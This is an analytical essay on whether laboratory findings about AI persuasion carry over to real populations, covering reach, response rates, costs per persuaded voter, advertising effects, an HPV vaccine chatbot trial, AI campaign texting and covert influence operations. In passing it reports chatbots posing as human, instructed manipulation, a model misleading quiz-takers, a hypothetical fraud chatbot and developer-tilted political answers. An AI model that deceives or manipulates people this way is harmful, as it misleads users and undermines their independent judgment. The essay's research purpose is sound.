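Even a lasting change of opinion has little effect on a country if hardly anyone has the conversation that causes it. To estimate what persuasive AI could do outside the laboratory, researchers need to know how many people a persuader can reach, how many of them will talk to it, how much one conversation changes their opinions, and how much of that change lasts. They also have to subtract the effect of persuasion by the other side. Experiments measure the effect of a conversation fairly well, and follow-up surveys show how it fades. But researchers learn almost nothing about reach or willingness from a paid study, because they recruit the participants and pay them to take part.

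### From one conversation to a whole population

As a rough equation:

average shift = reach × willingness × effect per conversation × share that persists − shift caused by opponents

Suppose a campaign can contact half of all adults, and a tenth of those have a proper conversation with its chatbot, so that 5% of adults have talked to it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of AI with human experts, the AI moved people by 12.9 points out of 100 straight after the conversation. An effect of that size would shift average opinion among all adults by 0.05 × 12.9 ≈ 0.65 points. Some ten months later, 1.9 points of the effect remained, which gives an average shift of about 0.1 points. The confidence interval for that lasting effect (0.4 to 3.3 points) corresponds to an average shift of 0.02 to 0.17 points.

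The quantities are multiplied together, so an error in any of them matters as much as the same percentage error in persuasiveness. If 1% rather than 10% of the people contacted are willing to chat, the immediate shift falls from 0.65 to 0.065 points.

Repetition could change the result in the other direction. Suppose the same 5% talk to the chatbot once a month for ten months. If each conversation only restores what has faded since the last one, their views never shift more than 12.9 points from where they began. But if the effects add up, and each earlier conversation still contributes at least 1.9 points, then after the tenth conversation their views will have shifted at least 12.9 + 9 × 1.9 = 30 points. The population's average would move by 0.65 points in the first case and at least 1.5 in the second. It could also move less than either if people grew bored or suspicious.

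Opponents can cancel much of the shift. If a rival campaign has equally effective conversations with 4% of the population, the net shift is only 0.01 × 12.9 ≈ 0.13 points. A chatbot conversation may also replace one with a human canvasser, in which case it adds only the difference between their effects, which was 12.9 − 7.3 = 5.6 points in the same follow-up sample.

A small shift can decide a close election. In the American study by Lin and colleagues, about one person in 25 changed their choice of candidate after talking with a language model. If a campaign used a model to talk with 5% of voters just before an election, and one in 25 of them switched to its candidate, 0.2% of all voters would change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 0.4 percentage points. That would reverse a result of 50.1% to 49.9%, but not one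 of 51% to 49%. If the conversations took place months earlier, much of the effect would probably have worn off by election day.

An average shift is the wrong measure for fraud, because a few successes are enough to do serious harm. If a fraudster's chatbot talks to 10,000 people and gets £5,000 out of one in 200 of them, it takes £250,000 from 50 people without changing public opinion. Akbulut and colleagues point out that a minor harm to each person can also add up to a major harm to society.

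### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot as well as the cost of persuading them. They first compared chatbots with videos. In one experiment, 5,198 Americans chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that they should, or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot and the teacher's video each raised support by roughly 13 percentage points at first, and support was still roughly 5 points higher about a month later. In a second experiment with 5,267 people and three policies, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

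The researchers then tested whether people would talk to a political chatbot outside a survey. They bought Meta ads inviting users to chat. One version offered $1 and the other offered no payment. To calculate the cost per persuaded voter from the cost per conversation, they assumed the same lasting effect as in the first experiment, which was 5 persuaded voters per 100 conversations.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter |
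|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, participants from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage over advertisements depends on how much of each one's effect remains outside a survey. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would keep all of its effect and an advertisement only 1%. That was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they had asked about advertisements, and the median was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would persuade 0.7% of its viewers, and each persuaded voter would cost about $7, far less than with any of the chatbots.

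The researchers also used a high price for advertising, $50 per 1,000 views, which political practitioners had given them from the 2024 election. Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $5 and $16, even if advertisements kept only 1% of their effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the two methods differently and may have overstated the chatbot's effect, but their estimates can't show that AI persuasion is cheaper than advertising.

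The experiments may also have underestimated how persuasive the chatbots could be. The instructions drew on training materials for canvassers and told the model to listen, build rapport and show compassion. In the Levers study, this kind of approach worked less well than an instruction to use facts. Chen's chatbots also typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, while the AI persuaders of 2026 wrote almost that many in a single message. A current model with better instructions would probably persuade more people for the same money.

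A campaign would still have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (just under 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing it to 130 million American adults would lead to 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. At the same price per conversation, this would cost roughly $4 million. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle. A national campaign could therefore easily afford the conversations, but at this response rate about 99% of the people who saw the advertisement would not have one.

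### The case against alarm

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments but regards persuasiveness as the easy part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit what persuasive AI can do for the foreseeable future, whether someone uses it to help people stop smoking or to swindle them.

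The response to Chen's advertisements supports his point about attention. Research on political advertising supports his point about existing views, because even people who watch an advertisement barely change their minds. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*) tested 49 advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants watched either a campaign advertisement or one for car insurance, then rated the candidates. On average, a campaign advertisement moved the rating of its target by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

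A small average effect could hide a large effect on some people, but Coppock and colleagues found little sign of this. The effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attacks and positive messages. Their study came out in 2020, before persuasive chatbots, but campaigns had already spent decades trying to match messages to voters.

Experiments with real votes had similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions had only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote. In a preprint, Coppock and colleagues quote an earlier review by Kalla and Broockman, who concluded that in general elections "any persuasion near election day fails reliably".

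A conversation with an AI may be more persuasive than an advertisement. In the US election study, the models moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris, about three times the average effect of an advertisement in 2016, although the candidates and questions were different. Simon adds that conversations in the Levers study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues found no such advantage over video, perhaps because professionally made video holds attention better than a page of text, or because of the instructions the researchers gave the chatbot.

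The advertising results are also only partly reassuring. Coppock and colleagues measured the effect of one additional advertisement in a campaign that broadcast hundreds of thousands. They point out that small effects could add up over many viewings and decide a close election. The effect was about the same in battleground states, where people see far more political advertising, so an additional message apparently still works on people who have already seen many. That would make repeated persuasion more of a concern.

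### Why laboratory results may exaggerate the risk

Participants give a persuader much more attention than most people would. In the 2026 comparison, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid for every conversation. The advertisement offering $1 led 102 people to write to Chen's chatbot, but 29 never wrote a second message. Laboratory studies therefore almost certainly exaggerate the effect of an average contact. It is harder to say by how much, because Chen and colleagues did not measure the opinions of people who came through Meta and instead assumed that the chatbot would persuade them just as well.

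People on survey panels have chosen to answer questions for money, and may be more open to a stranger's arguments than the rest of the population. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping subgroups by age, politics, personality and other characteristics. The AI had a significant lead over humans in 45 of them, so the lead probably doesn't depend on one unusual type of participant. But a paid panel excludes people who would never join one, so the results probably exaggerate the effect on the general public.

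Most experiments also present only one side of an issue, while people outside the lab hear from journalists, friends and rival campaigns too. Competing messages clearly reduce the net effect when both sides are equally active, and they may explain why opinions on policy drift back within months. It is less certain whether they make a single conversation less persuasive at the time, since the election experiments found an effect during real campaigns.

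Researchers often choose topics on which people have weak or moderate views. In the 2026 comparison, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. An experiment on an obscure policy therefore tends to exaggerate how easily an AI could change opinions on a familiar one.

### Why they may understate it

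In most experiments, people talk to an unfamiliar persuader only once. People may listen more to an AI they have relied on for months. Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached to them, but that such long-term contact would also cost more.

There is also some evidence that familiarity can make people more cautious. In the quiz that paid people for correct answers, participants grew less willing to accept Claude's wrong answers as the quiz went on. But Claude misled them often and within a few minutes. Someone who had received good advice from an assistant for a year would have little reason to suspect a bad investment recommendation before the harm was done. A longer relationship could therefore increase or reduce people's caution, and the large persuasion experiments have been too short to show which.

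Researchers also avoid recruiting people who might suffer most. Kremidas-Courtney (2026), in *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI*, describes a scientific review of cases in which sustained chatbot use seemed to feed delusional thinking in vulnerable people. The review attributes this "amplification spiral" partly to chatbots imitating how a user speaks, such as their word choice and sentence length.

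Such cases differ from the experiments in more than the choice of participants, because the chatbot may not have been instructed to persuade anyone. They also can't show how common the problem is, and they can't always separate cause from effect, because developing delusions may lead someone to spend more time with a chatbot. Still, a study that leaves out vulnerable people can easily miss rare, severe harm, so laboratory results probably understate the danger to such people.

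Experiments that avoid dangerous topics understate the harm from each successful attempt at persuasion and may overstate how often a chatbot would succeed. Persuading someone to join a violent group does far more harm than changing their mind about car-free streets, but most people also resist it much more strongly, so the chatbot would probably succeed less often.

The evidence on deception is also mixed. In Chen's first experiment, the chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI. Its persuasive effect differed by 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. But in the COVID-19 study by Ballot and colleagues, the supposed human was nearly twice as persuasive. In Google DeepMind's study, explicit instructions to manipulate added only a little to the effect of a hidden goal. None of these deceptions lasted longer than a conversation,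 whereas a romance scammer may spend weeks being kind and truthful before telling the crucial lie. Researchers don't know how much those weeks add to the lie's effect.

### A vaccine chatbot in Chinese schools

Researchers can test persuasion on more serious decisions if the persuader recommends something that benefits the participants. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. The researchers recruited parents of girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, from 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. They randomly assigned whole classes instead of individual parents, which reduces the risk that parents in the control group will use the chatbot through a classmate's family.

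For two weeks, parents in half of the classes had access to the chatbot, while parents in the other half received only the usual vaccine promotion. By the end, 7.1% of the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or made an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the control group. Most of these parents had made an appointment but not yet vaccinated their daughter (75 of the 92 in the chatbot group and 24 of the 25 in the control group). Parents usually had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 to $183 per dose, so they were risking much more than a £1 bonus from the researchers.

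The chatbot had no significant effect on how willing parents said they were to vaccinate their daughters, or on their confidence in the vaccine. Had the researchers measured only attitudes, they would have concluded that it persuaded nobody. Almost three quarters of the Chinese parents were willing before the trial began. Many may have needed an answer to a practical question more than an argument, and 69% of the chatbot's users asked about the right age for vaccination or who was eligible. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the extra signatures also came from people who already supported the cause.

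The trial also shows how much people's willingness to talk depends on who invites them. Class teachers recruited the parents, and about 90% of those eligible took part. Hou and colleagues could confirm that 81% of the parents in the chatbot group used it, compared with the 0.9% who held a conversation after seeing Chen's advertisement. The median session lasted 2.9 minutes. A brief conversation can evidently accompany a substantial change in behaviour when people trust the source and already want to act.

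It is less clear how much of the change came from the chatbot's arguments. The control group had no neutral chatbot, so the invitation alone may have reminded some parents to make an appointment. Parents with the chatbot were also much more likely to consult a health professional about the vaccine (49% compared with 18%), and the professional may have persuaded them. Some of the vaccinations counted at two weeks might also have happened a few months later anyway.

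Most importantly, the chatbot was encouraging parents to follow the World Health Organization's advice. A chatbot that argued against the vaccine would have had to overcome that advice, the teachers' support and most parents' own wishes. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot can influence an important decision in ordinary life. It provides little evidence of how well one could talk parents into a harmful decision, and no ethics board would allow an experiment to test that.

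### Campaigns that text with AI

Political campaigns already use AI to talk to voters who have not signed up for a study. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that in the United States, a person almost always writes and sends the first text message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. One supplier, Convos, says it helped ten campaigns in 2025 and had reached about half of its target of more than 100 for 2026.

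Another supplier, Vector Political, claims to have sent 2.5 million messages in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per 100 messages, similar to the response to Chen's advertisement, although some voters may have received several messages. The company also says that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, which would mean that 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted have a long conversation.

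These numbers come from a company that sells the service, and the report includes no independent check. Even if correct, they measure engagement, not persuasion. Someone who sends ten texts may be an enthusiastic supporter or arguing with the bot for fun. Suppliers also say their clients prefer not to be named, which makes the practice harder to study.

Others in the industry are sceptical. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. She doubts that the best use of AI is to revive a channel people already hate. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting platform, considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He competes with the AI suppliers, so he has a commercial interest too. North Dakota and California require campaigns that use a virtual assistant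 to say so in the first message.

Campaigns could measure the effect quite easily by randomly choosing which voters on their list receive messages from the AI and then surveying everyone on the list. Official records could also show whether the contacted voters turned out at a higher rate than the others, though not whom they voted for. But the voters would not have consented to take part, and the public would learn nothing from these experiments if the campaigns kept the results to themselves.

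### Reports of covert operations

Covert propagandists are even less likely to publish their results, so most evidence about them has to come from the companies whose models they use. Citing a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse, Hackenburg and colleagues write that covert influence operations reportedly use AI for two-way conversations with the public.

A developer can see what its customers ask a model to write, so its report can provide good evidence that someone attempted an influence operation and how they went about it. The report usually can't show whether anyone changed their mind. That would require knowing what the targets believed beforehand and what similar people who never received the messages believed afterwards. Even the number of replies may mislead, because some could come from bots.

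These reports also cover only the operations a company has noticed and chosen to describe. Careless operators are easier to catch, and somebody who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't appear in a developer's records. A rise in reported cases could therefore mean that misuse has increased or that detection has improved, and a lack of reports would not prove that covert persuasion is rare.

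The Reddit experiment measured responses to hidden AI persuaders more directly, but without consent or a record of people's earlier opinions. To come closer to real conditions without repeating its ethical mistakes, researchers could ask volunteers for permission to send them persuasive messages at some point over the next six months, without saying when, from whom or about what. Only some would get the messages, but everyone would answer occasional surveys on many subjects. The topics would have to remain harmless, and volunteers would be more watchful than the general public. But researchers could measure how many people ignored the messages when nobody was paying them to read them.

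### Who already has people's attention

The attention bottleneck mainly restricts outsiders who have to interrupt people to reach them. It matters much less to companies that run popular chatbots, because their users start the conversation and want an answer. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people now use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics.

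A slight bias could then have a noticeable effect even if the company bought no advertisements and the chatbot said nothing false. Suppose that 30% of adults ask a chatbot about an election and its answers move them by 1 point towards one candidate. The average shift would be 0.3 points, almost half the immediate effect of the campaign that reached 5% of the population with a highly persuasive AI.

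Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models. Organisations that can afford the most capable systems might also gain an advantage. The researchers don't predict that this will happen, and they think cheap persuasion might also help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals, or leave citizens better informed if the models are accurate.

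They also share some of Simon's doubts. Platforms may use stricter identity checks to keep AI persuaders out, and people may learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, although labels have had little effect so far. Simon's argument is most convincing for a campaign that sends unsolicited messages about a familiar issue. It is weaker for a chatbot that people consult every day, because its users are already paying attention and may have no firm view on what they ask.

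Bias of this kind is also easier to study with consent than a covert campaign is. Researchers can regularly ask the leading chatbots the same questions about candidates and policies, then pay volunteers to read the answers and rate their own opinions before and after. The researchers don't have to invent identities or lie, because the volunteers read only what millions of other users might see anyway.
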